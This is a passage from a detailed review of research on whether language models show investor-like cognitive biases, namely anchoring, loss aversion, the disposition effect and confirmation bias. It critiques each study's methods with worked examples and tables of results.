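| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The stronger models generally anchored less, and all six anchored on a smaller share of the irrelevant-number questions than of the two-step ones. The relative difference was largest for Qwen3, which anchored on a third of the two-step questions, where the number might have been a hint, but on only 5 per cent of the irrelevant-number questions, where it clearly wasn't. That is closer to sensible behaviour than the overall figure of 22 per cent suggests.

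Huang and colleagues put the human anchoring index at about 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor at least as much as people do. Six of the 11 models did, but only two scored above the human range.

Their scoring probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. They ignore the sign of the index, so a model that moves away from the anchor counts as anchored. For the irrelevant numbers, they instead measure how much the answers change, in either direction, when the slot machine appears. But at ordinary settings a model's answers vary from run to run even without the slot machine, so a model whose estimates of a pelican's weight vary more starts with a higher score.

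Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided run-to-run variation by calculating the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then taking the average answer weighted by those probabilities. The questions were variations on the one about African countries in the United Nations, with anchors of 10 and 65. The median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points (an index of 0.13), compared with 20 points (0.36) in the original human experiment. However, the models were small and old even in 2025 (GPT-2 was one of them), and the human figure comes from a single question.

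### Confidence

An earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, described in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), found that a model's resistance to an anchor depends on its confidence. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while anchors easily swayed models with low confidence, including accurate ones.

When a new figure is real evidence, an investor with a shaky opinion should give it more weight than an investor with a firm one. But a random number deserves no weight however unsure the investor is, so the pattern looks like a sensible rule applied to irrelevant numbers. A more mundane explanation is that when several answers are nearly tied, a small nudge is enough to change which one the model gives.

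In either case, anchoring should be worse for companies about which a model has little information, so a test on famous shares could understate anchoring on obscure ones. A model's own estimate also isn't necessarily accurate just because an anchor doesn't change it.

### Looking inside the models

Three of these studies also try to trace the anchor's influence.

Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four parts, one of them the anchor, and ran each model on all 16 combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to a combination of the other parts. This contribution often did not match the models' behaviour. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates with the higher anchor, even though the anchor's average contribution usually fell.

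The mismatch can arise because the study averages the contribution over all 101 possible answers, whereas the estimate depends only on how likely the answers are relative to one another. If an anchor makes every answer twice as likely, the average contribution rises but the estimate doesn't change. The mismatch is therefore little evidence of what causes anchoring, and the paper makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

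Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with part of its input corrupted, and copied internal states from the normal run into the corrupted one, one position and layer at a time. If copying a state restores the original answer, the model was using information in that state to produce the answer. The states for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, which the researchers take to mean that anchoring is shallow. They tested only one model on ten questions, all chosen because the model had anchored on them. The states for the anchor also mattered no more than those for the question's subject.

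The circuit study by Owusu and colleagues is the most thorough of the three. It uses 100 questions with nine possible answers each. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49. A sentence about a slot machine contains either the anchor or a string of Xs of the same length. The study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

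All four models' answers moved towards the anchors. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor averages was 34 per cent of the range of answers for the instruction-trained Qwen and 9 per cent for the instruction-trained Llama. Because the options run roughly from the low anchor to the high one, these figures are close to anchoring indices of 0.34 and 0.09.

The researchers then ranked the connections between the model's internal parts by how much of the anchor's influence each seemed to carry. To check a ranking, they ran the prompt with the Xs and overwrote all but the top-ranked connections with values from the anchored run. If the model still prefers the correct answer as strongly as it did without an anchor, the top-ranked connections account for the effect.

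On a scale where 1 is best, the most reliable method of choosing connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while choosing whole components scored 0.36 to 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" components, although choosing smaller units usually gives higher scores on this kind of test.

High and low anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and the connections found with one worked nearly as well for the other. The important connections came early in Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so anchoring isn't shallow in every model. Instruction training also changed which connections mattered. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5 per cent of connections recovered 92 per cent of the effect when the researchers ranked them in that model, but only 29 per cent when they ranked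 them in the instruction-trained version.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal states and the preference between answers changed with them. It shows which connections carry the influence of an irrelevant number, but not why the number has any influence. The test compares a number with a row of Xs, so these might simply be the connections the model uses to read any number in a prompt. If so, blocking them would also stop it from using relevant numbers, such as last year's earnings. Repeating the test with a relevant number would help settle this. Results from small models choosing from nine options are also weak evidence about a large model that reasons at length before naming a price.

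### Haggling over a price

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist, the classified advertising site, with two negotiations per item in each condition. In one condition, the prompt told the seller to open above its target price. In another, the buyer also knew that the seller was doing this.

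The table shows the average final price, converted from the paper's scores, on a scale from the buyer's target (0 per cent) to the seller's target (100 per cent). Each buyer faced a copy of the same model, except that o1 bargained with GPT-4o and QwQ with Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
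| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 50% | 67% | 49% |

These effects are large. GPT-4o's buyers paid almost as much as the seller wanted, yet in 32 of 50 closely read conversations they reported being more satisfied than buyers who had paid less, probably because they treated talking the seller down from a high price as a success.

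Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. QwQ clearly was, but anchoring worsened o1's results as much as GPT-4o's when o1 had no information about the seller's strategy, and o1 did better only when it had that information.

Much of this may not be anchoring in the strict sense. In one negotiation over an apartment, the ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the seller with the extra instruction opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, an index of 1.5. An anchor that only pulls an estimate towards itself can't produce an index above 1, although a result from one pair of conversations could easily be due to chance.

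A seller told to start high may also bargain harder throughout. An asking price is evidence of what the seller will accept, so a buyer who raises an offer in response isn't necessarily being irrational. Giving the buyer the same scripted seller with two different opening prices would isolate the effect of the price.

### Valuations and orders

There is less evidence from financial forecasting. Auburn University's *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) put 25 investment questions to 48 models and found several investor-like errors, including anchoring. The valuations in Yee and Koh's experiments were also correlated with irrelevant starting values. The correlation measures how consistently the valuations followed the starting values, but not how far they moved. It could be high even if a model only shifted its valuations one cent toward the starting value each time.

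More detailed numbers come from a stock-ordering task called the newsvendor problem. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, asked three models how many units of a product to order before knowing the demand, which was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and unsold units are worthless. If a unit costs 3 francs, ordering one more is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is above 3 in 12, so the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, the chance must be above 9 in 12, so the best order is 75.

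People tend to order too close to the average demand of about 150, which is commonly explained as anchoring on that average. In a later experiment, the researchers gave the models the formula for the best order and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every possible order made a profit.

| Average order | 3 francs, no formula | 9 francs, no formula | 3 francs, formula | 9 francs, formula |
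|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 1,125 | 975 |
| People | 177 | 134 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 1,112 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 1,126 | 976 |
| LLaMA 8B | 148 | 158 | 1,002 | 1,001 |

Without the formula, the models barely reacted to the cost. Tripling it should cut the order by 150 units, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by about 7, and LLaMA raised its order slightly. Anchoring on the average demand of 150 doesn't fully explain this. Someone who starts at 150 and adjusts too little towards 75 ends up between the two, as people did, but all three models ordered more than 150.

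The paper's summary says that the biases persisted even when the models had the formula. This was true of LLaMA and, to a small extent, of GPT-4, which sometimes worked out an answer and then adjusted it to reduce risk. But GPT-4o was almost perfect with the formula, so its earlier errors look more like a failure to recall or apply the right method than a bias that knowledge can't fix.

In the same experiment, the previous round's demand is a cleaner anchor. The prompt gives the full range of demand, so one more result should not affect the next order. But in the version without the formula, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their next order towards the latest demand 83 to 100 per cent of the time after their largest misses. People did so 17 to 38 per cent of the time and mostly kept the same order.

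## Loss aversion and choices under risk

The price an investor paid for a share can anchor their estimate of its value. Investors also often measure gains and losses from that price, so a share now at $90 is a gain for someone who paid $80 and a loss for someone who paid $100. Loss aversion concerns how differently people treat gains and losses. Studies of language models often use the term for two other patterns as well, so a model can look strongly loss-averse in one study and barely so in another.

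### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people don't normally think about small bets in terms of their total wealth. Someone offered a $20 coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20. Prospect theory therefore scores each outcome as a change from a starting point, called the reference point. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

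value of a gain of x = x^α

value of a loss of x = −λ × x^β

The standard estimates for people are about 0.88 for the exponents α and β and about 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient λ (lambda). An exponent below 1 means each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. At λ = 1, gains and losses of the same size count equally.

With these numbers, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. A coin toss between the two averages −36, so the person turns it down. The prize would have to be about $251 before they accepted. (This leaves out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.)

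### Loss aversion, risk aversion and risk-seeking

Loss aversion means λ is above 1. It affects choices about mixed bets, in which the same coin toss can win or lose money.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, and it can appear even when no loss is possible. In the formula, a sure $500 is worth 237, while a coin toss for $1,000 is worth 218. The preference for the sure money comes entirely from α, because λ applies only to losses.

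People also tend to become risk-seeking when a question presents the outcomes as losses. A sure loss of $500 is worth −534 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000 is worth −491, so the gamble is now the better option. This doesn't depend on λ either. Setting λ to 1 gives values of −237 and −218, so the gamble is still better.

Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions from 1979 tests for this switch. The questions give people different starting sums so that the final outcomes are the same in both: $1,500 for sure, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. The first question presents these outcomes as gains and the second as losses.

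Financial Advisor reprints both questions with their results. In the first, 84 per cent of participants took the sure gain, and in the second, 69 per cent of a different group took the gamble. If the two groups were alike, at least 53 per cent of people would have made both choices.

Switching from the sure option to the gamble does not show loss aversion, although it is often presented that way, because neither question contains a mixed bet. Someone with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and the usual exponents would make the same switch, while someone with strong loss aversion but exponents of exactly 1 would be indifferent in both questions. A person who was risk-averse about their final wealth would take the sure option both times.

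The distinction also matters when researchers estimate the loss-aversion parameter λ from a model's choices. If every option is a loss, λ multiplies all of them, so raising it has the same effect as making the model pick the better option more consistently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that researchers can't tell from such choices whether a model is more loss-averse or more consistent.

Mixed bets aren't a perfect test of loss aversion either, because ordinary risk aversion can also make someone refuse them. But risk aversion is a weak explanation when the stakes are small. Anyone risk-averse enough to refuse slightly favourable bets of a few dollars at any level of wealth would also have to refuse extremely favourable bets with large stakes.

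### How heavily models weigh losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, mainly studied how models say winning or losing money would feel. They also had nine chat models choose between coin tosses and sure amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model did the task 30 times with different sets of bets, and a third of the bets combined a possible gain with a possible loss.

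Estimates of the loss aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick. These two estimates are the least reliable, because GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that had the worse average payoff, and no version of the value function fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. Estimates for the other seven models were between 1.03 and 1.19, far below the usual human estimate of 2.25 but close to the lowest human estimate of 1.07.

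The λ of 1.19 is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even that figure is a little misleading, because the fitted formula allowed gains and losses to have different exponents. λ is therefore the ratio only for amounts of £1. For £10, the formula gives Claude a ratio of about 1.05.

Some of what remains may be a tendency to play safe when the options are tied. If a coin toss wins or loses the same amount, a model that maximises its average payoff has no reason to prefer playing or declining. Most of the nine models usually took the sure option when the average payoffs were equal. In a second task about buying stocks, some sets of choices followed the average payoff almost perfectly, and the models always declined ties. The formula gave these sets a λ of about 1.1, but Marks and Vollberg don't interpret this value, because any λ slightly above 1 would produce the same choices.

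GPT-4o's score of 1.09 in the study by Yechiam and Tarabeih could have the same explanation. Every coin toss in that study could win $6, and the possible loss went up in whole dollars. For each run, the researchers divided $6 by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two results. A model that accepts a possible loss of $5 but declines the even bet at $6 scores:

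(6 ÷ 6 + 6 ÷ 5) ÷ 2 = 1.10

The model would score 1.09 even if it weighed gains and losses equally. If it accepted the even bet and refused at $7, it would score 0.93. A score of 1.09 is therefore no real evidence of loss aversion.

Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate single outcomes from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), each in a separate prompt. Eight of the nine models generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of human loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 almost the maximum score, but rated losses of that size only about halfway down the scale. When two models rated all the outcomes in one list, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. These ratings aren't evidence that models feel anything, and they are a poor guide to whether a model will avoid losses, since most of the same models were close to neutral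 when they had to choose.

### Stakes, models and added text

The studies can be compared most clearly on GPT-4o, which two of them tested. In the table, the bets with losses of up to $10 come from Yechiam and Tarabeih, and those with a $100 loss come from Yee and Koh.

| Text accompanying the bets | Largest possible loss | λ for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 1.09 |
| Abstract reporting very weak loss aversion in people | $10 | 1.04 |
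| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people | $10 | 1.79 |
| Profile of a rational investor | $100 | 1.18 |
| Investor profile with the largest effect | $100 | 2.85 |

Making the loss ten times larger seems to matter much less than changing the text. This may be because the money was imaginary in both studies. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the rational profile could have suppressed some loss aversion that the larger stakes would otherwise have caused.

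The choice of model matters too. With the same rational profile and $100 loss, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a λ of 1.90. Gemini 3 Flash had a λ of only 1.04 in Marks and Vollberg's study, but the model, stakes and prompt all differed, so it isn't possible to say which accounts for the gap.

Describing other people's choices to a model can also shift its own. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told models about an invented study in which most people had either avoided losses or accepted bets freely. Qwen 2.5's λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse version and about 0.93 after the version with free betting. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the size of the invented study from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference. A model that treated the study as evidence should have given the larger one more weight, so this looks more like copying the choices described.

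Emotional instructions can have a more extreme effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered mixed coin tosses to Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons step by step. The model showed little loss aversion, but when the prompt asked for fear, it refused every bet. No prize on offer was big enough to make it accept, so λ could not be estimated. The fear prompt also nearly stopped the model from gambling when it had nothing to lose, which is general risk aversion and possibly just obedience to the instruction.

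Tak and colleagues also induced fear by directly changing the model's internal activity. The model then required a fixed extra gain before it would accept any loss, whereas a higher λ would raise the required gain in proportion to the loss. The number of rejected bets alone cannot distinguish these two effects.

### When the story changes the choice

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) studied the switch to risk-seeking. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning) made decisions in scenarios where they played a coach, a chief executive, a worker or a national leader. In each scenario they chose between three options with the same average payoff: a sure 0.5 points, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, or a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. Each scenario had one version that emphasised an opportunity and another that emphasised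 a threat, and each model answered each version 25 times.

If models behaved like the participants in 1979, they would choose the sure option less often in the loss version. The table shows how often the five models combined chose the sure option.

| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
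| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The effect therefore depends heavily on the story. In the career story, all five models became more cautious when facing a loss. Payne says in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but in the results the sports story produced by far the largest effect.

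Payne concludes that models have absorbed human biases along with human language, but the two versions of each story don't have the same final outcomes. In the championship game, the score is tied in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. A coach has good reason to secure a small lead when the score is tied, but might as well take a risk when playing safe means losing. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason, calling the riskiest option "the only realistic chance to significantly impact the score". Taking risks when far behind is ordinary sporting sense, although this gamble doesn't help much if the numbers are taken literally, since it can prevent only two more points.

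The reversed result in the career story is also easy to defend. The loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, and the sure option is a guaranteed job in a stable field, which most career advisers would recommend. The results for the border and maritime stories look more like the human pattern, but a country that has lost territory is in a different position from one that sees a chance to expand. Choosing differently in these situations doesn't violate expected utility theory, whereas it does in Kahneman and Tversky's pair.

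Payne also rewrote the problem in mathematical notation for GPT-4o and o3, and the framing effect disappeared. The models rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers when that response was allowed, and chose the sure option every time when they had to pick one.

This result is weak evidence that ordinary language causes the bias, because the mathematical prompt included the line V(Δ) = Δ, which defines the value of a change as exactly its size. That definition rules out loss aversion, risk aversion and risk-seeking, so indifference was the only correct answer. In its reasoning, o3 repeatedly cited the line to justify being risk-neutral. The experiment shows that the models can follow a stated value function, but it gives very little evidence about which one they use when the prompt doesn't state one.

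The forced choices are more informative. The options were tied, so taking the sure one every time shows a mild preference for safety, like the one in Marks and Vollberg's results. This could partly be a preference for the first option, because the published prompt listed the sure one first. A fairer comparison would keep the plain numbers, leave out the value function, and give different starting amounts so that the final totals match, as in the 1979 questions. It could also easily swap the order of the options, as the original *Prospect Theory* study did.

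### A gain compared with what?

The value function doesn't specify the reference point. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* gives the example of a share bought at $300 that rises to $400 and then falls to $350. The investor is $50 up on the purchase price but $50 down from the peak.

To see whether models compare the current price with the purchase price or with a record high or low, the researchers gave them $30,000 in cash and ten shares bought at $300 each. The current price was above or below $300, and it was either at a record high or low or had moved back from one. The table shows how often two of the three models sold in 100 trials; they bought in the rest.

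| Situation | GPT-4o sold | Qwen2.5 7B sold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, at a record high | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, down from the high | 85 | 87 |
| Loss, at a record low | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, up from the low | 13 | 20 |

The purchase price had a very large effect and the record prices a much smaller one. GPT-4o sold less often when a winning share had fallen from its peak, as you would expect if the fall counted partly as a loss, but Qwen did not. Qwen sold more often when a losing share had recovered somewhat, while GPT-4o's increase from 10 to 13 could easily be chance. These results give some support to the idea that the reference point varies with context, though the effect differed between the two models.

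The paper calls all of this loss aversion, which it defines as caution with gains and risk-seeking with losses. That is the switch described earlier, and the experiment doesn't estimate λ. The experiment also gave models no option to hold, so a model with a losing share had to buy more or sell. Buying more after a fall may just reflect a prediction that the price would recover.

The prompt also told models to keep their portfolios balanced, but this instruction doesn't explain selling after a rise very well. The shares were only about 6 to 14 per cent of the portfolio, so a model that took the instruction literally would have bought in every situation.

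In the full market simulation, up to five of the 1,000 agents used Llama 3.1 8B. In one run, five of these agents bought 102 times and sold 291 times when the price was at a record high, although they bought and sold almost equally overall. This pattern is consistent with a reference point at the old peak, but a trader who thought the price had risen too far would also sell.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

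Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value sooner than shares that have lost value, a pattern known as the disposition effect. A standard economic argument is that the purchase price shouldn't matter, because it doesn't affect what the share will earn next.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for the effect in simulated markets with agents based on 14 models. As in Henning and colleagues' markets, the share was always worth 14. Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and traded for 20 rounds. Before trading, it forecast the price for the current round and for 2, 5 and 10 rounds ahead, and it earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

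The researchers recorded whether each agent was a net seller, meaning that it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy. They compared agents whose shares were worth more than their average purchase price with agents whose shares weren't. Having a gain raised the chance of being a net seller by 3.9 percentage points after controlling for differences between agents, rounds and simulations, and by 3.3 points after also controlling for the agent's own average forecast. Both results are statistically significant, though the effect is fairly small.

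Controlling for forecasts is a strength, because an agent could reasonably sell winners if it expects them to fall. The result suggests that such expectations don't fully explain the selling. However, the control doesn't rule out every other good reason to sell.

The agents hadn't bought their first four shares, so Ouyang and Sui assigned these a purchase price of 14, equal to the fundamental value. For an agent that had bought nothing since, a share therefore showed a "gain" exactly when it was overpriced. Average prices rose above 14 in the early rounds, so gains and overpricing probably coincided often.

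Suppose the price is 16 and an agent forecasts that it will stay there for the next ten rounds. The average dividend of 0.7 is then a return of about 4.4 per cent, while cash earns 5 per cent. The agent should sell even though it expects no fall in the price, and the sale will look like taking profits too early.

Even if the purchase price does influence the agents, loss aversion may not be the reason. Take an investor who paid $100 for a share that is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 next. Using the standard exponent of 0.88:

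| Current price | Value of selling | Value of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 14.0 | 12.8 | Sell |
| $80, λ = 1 | −14.0 | −12.8 | Hold |
| $80, λ = 2.25 | −31.4 | −28.9 | Hold |

The investor sells the winner and keeps the loser with or without loss aversion, because the exponent alone makes the investor risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

Loss aversion can even work against it. If the share could move by $30 instead, a share at $80 might climb back to $110 or fall to $50. Someone with λ = 1 would clearly hold it, but at λ = 2.25 holding and selling are almost equally attractive, because the possible further loss weighs much more relative to the possible gain.

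Other explanations don't involve the value function. An agent might sell after a rise to stop one share from dominating its portfolio, or because it is repeating the common advice to "take profits", which surely appears many times in the training text. Marks and Vollberg's estimates of λ near 1 are another reason to doubt that loss aversion is the main cause, although only a few models are in both studies.

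Ouyang and Sui also tried prompts that encouraged a particular bias in every agent. Encouraging loss aversion lowered what appears to be the average market price from 16.96 to 14.09, almost exactly the share's true value, presumably because the agents became less willing to overpay. The price was 15.22 when the prompts encouraged the disposition effect, but that drop could be due to chance.

A cleaner test would compare agents in the same market and round that have the same forecasts and number of shares but different purchase prices. If the price is 14, an agent that paid 12 has a gain and an agent that paid 16 has a loss, and neither is holding an overpriced share. If the agent with the gain still sells more often, the purchase price is affecting the decision. The researchers could then offer each model some mixed bets and some bets with only gains or only losses, and check whether λ or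 the exponents better predict which models show this effect.

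## Confirmation bias in investment analysis

An investor may keep a losing share because they still believe in the company and read each new report as support for that belief. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do something similar by identifying views the models already held about real companies and then presenting opposing arguments. The models often kept their views, which the paper calls confirmation bias. However, a model that starts with a strong opinion can also keep it after weighing the new evidence without bias.

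### Finding out what a model already thinks

The experiment covers 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for the previous five years. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent four arguments for buying each company's shares and four for selling them. Every argument had to imply a price change of exactly 5 per cent. One argument for selling eBay was that its sales abroad were slowing, so the shares would fall by 5 per cent.

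Six other models then read equal numbers of buy and sell arguments about a company and had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. They did this ten times per stock, with the arguments in a new random order each time, and the researchers repeated the whole process three times. The score for a stock is:

π = (buy answers − sell answers) ÷ (buy answers + sell answers)

A model that answers "buy" eight times out of ten scores 0.6, and one that always answers "sell" scores −1. Because the arguments for buying and selling balance each other, Lee and colleagues attribute any preference for one answer to what the model learned about the company in training.

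The table gives average scores for each model's most and least favoured sectors, and for the largest 25% and smallest 25% of the companies. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how often the model answered "sell" in its most favoured sector.

| Model | Highest sector | Lowest sector | Largest companies | Smallest companies | "Sell" answers in highest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
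| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 44% |

Technology was the favourite sector of every model except Llama, which slightly preferred energy. All six models also scored the largest companies higher than the smallest, although even the smallest were in the S&P 500. The researchers suggest this is because famous companies and industries appear more often in the training text. The two preferences may overlap, since many of the largest American companies are technology companies.

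For Llama and DeepSeek, the differences between sectors are smaller than the general lean towards buying. Some of that lean may come from word order, because the published prompt always names "buy" before "sell" and models sometimes favour the first option. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, varied the order of the two words. Llama 4 Scout's average score fell from about 0.86 in the first study to 0.62, and Mistral Small's fell from about 0.16 to −0.03. Other settings changed too, so word order may not explain the whole drop.

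A high score can also come from a weak opinion, because the score measures how consistently the model favours one side, not how strongly. Someone who thinks a share is 51 per cent likely to rise, and who has to choose, can reasonably answer "buy" ten times out of ten.

Lee and colleagues tested investment styles separately. They paired a momentum argument, that a price trend would continue, with a contrarian argument that it would reverse. Each type of argument supported buying half the time, so a general preference for "buy" couldn't affect the result. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did so by a very small margin.

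This may partly reflect how the arguments were written. In the published Apple example, the momentum argument is that the shares have broken below a key average and will keep falling. The contrarian argument is that the shares have fallen, but by too much, and it includes reasons why. Only the contrarian argument includes a response to the other side, and a model could prefer it for that reason alone.

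### What would a coin score?

An early version of the paper ignored the sign of the score, so ten "sell" answers counted the same as ten "buy" answers. In that version, scores ranged across sectors from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.34 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1.

Without the sign, a model with no preference at all doesn't score 0. Ten tosses of a fair coin come out exactly 5–5 only about a quarter of the time:

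| Split | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 0 |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 0.2 |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 0.4 |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 0.6 |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 1 |

The average is 0.246, so GPT-4.1's scores should be compared with about 0.25. They are above chance, but not by much. A model that gave its preferred answer about 64 to 73 per cent of the time on every stock would score 0.34 to 0.48.

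The signed score fixes this problem, because a coin averages 0. But it can also hide preferences, since a model that strongly favours half the companies in a sector and strongly disfavours the other half also averages 0. GPT-4.1's signed scores are close to 0 while its unsigned scores are above the coin's, so it probably had preferences for and against individual companies that cancelled out in the averages.

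### Trying to change the model's mind

For the second stage, Lee and colleagues took the group of stocks that each model favoured most and strengthened the case against its preference. The flip rate is the share of answers that go against the original preference:

φ = answers that reverse the preference ÷ all answers

In one version, the opposing arguments outnumbered the supporting ones, for example by three to two. When a model was given only opposing arguments, it reversed its preference almost every time. With even one supporting argument added, it did so much less often. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers least when the two sides were close in number, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed theirs more readily.

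The other version kept the number of arguments on each side equal and made the opposing ones stronger. It used the momentum and contrarian arguments, so the preference being challenged was usually for the contrarian side. The supporting argument still predicted a 5 per cent move, while the opposing one predicted a move of 6, 8, 10 or 15 per cent. Even at 15 per cent, most of the models flipped less than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped the most.

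Lee and colleagues conclude that models with stronger preferences are less likely to change their answers, but some of this relationship is built into the measure. In its favourite sector, GPT-4.1 answered "sell" about 44 per cent of the time when the arguments were balanced, so it had a high "flip rate" before anyone tried to change its answer. Llama started at about 4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most flexible model in the momentum test, also had the weakest preference there. A model that ignored the arguments and answered by coin toss would have a flip rate of 50 per cent and seem fairly flexible. It would be fairer to measure how much a model's answers change from the balanced condition.

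### A strong opinion can look like a closed mind

Suppose an investor thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that buying a share is right. Each argument for buying doubles the odds, and each argument for selling halves them. This investor weighs both sides equally and follows Bayes' rule exactly.

| Arguments for buying | Arguments for selling | Odds that buying is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 to 1 | Buy |
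| 2 | 3 | 3 to 2 | Buy |
| 0 | 2 | 3 to 4 | Sell |
| 0 | 3 | 3 to 8 | Sell |

The investor keeps their view when the arguments are three to two against it and changes it when all the arguments oppose it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern, so their result can't prove confirmation bias.

The 3 to 1 odds may themselves be unreasonable. Investors already know that Microsoft is a successful company, and its share price reflects that. A model that is very confident the shares will rise may have an unprompted bias, but that error is in its starting belief. Confirmation bias would be an additional error in how it treats new evidence.

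The paper's uncertainty test has the same problem. Lee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, which had strong preferences, with GPT-4.1, which had weak ones. They measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when "buy" and "sell" are equally likely. DeepSeek-V3's entropy was low when the arguments were balanced and much higher when more of them opposed its preference. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern. Lee and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty to cognitive dissonance.

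An ideal Bayesian would do this too. Someone who starts 90 per cent sure has an entropy of 0.47. If new evidence cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were, their confidence falls to 69 per cent and their entropy rises to 0.89. The same evidence lowers the entropy of someone who starts at 50 per cent from 1 to 0.72. If anything, the result shows that DeepSeek was taking the opposing arguments into account.

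The stronger opposing arguments are harder to explain away. If a model takes the numbers at face value, a predicted 15 per cent move should easily outweigh a 5 per cent one. But a sceptical reader may find the larger prediction less believable, and someone who thinks price trends are meaningless would dismiss a momentum argument whatever the number.

The models' explanations sometimes misdescribe the evidence. For the oil company Diamondback, one model added up two predicted rises of 5 per cent and two predicted falls of 5 per cent and called the net effect positive. This looks like confirmation bias, but the prompt left the model little choice, because it had to pick a side and give a reason. Analysts don't usually justify a recommendation by saying that the arguments are evenly balanced and they like the company.

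### Evidence with a known weight

Evidence whose correct effect is known can separate the two explanations. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used such evidence with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. It then received advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy. The second model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose whether the advice agreed with the first model's answer.

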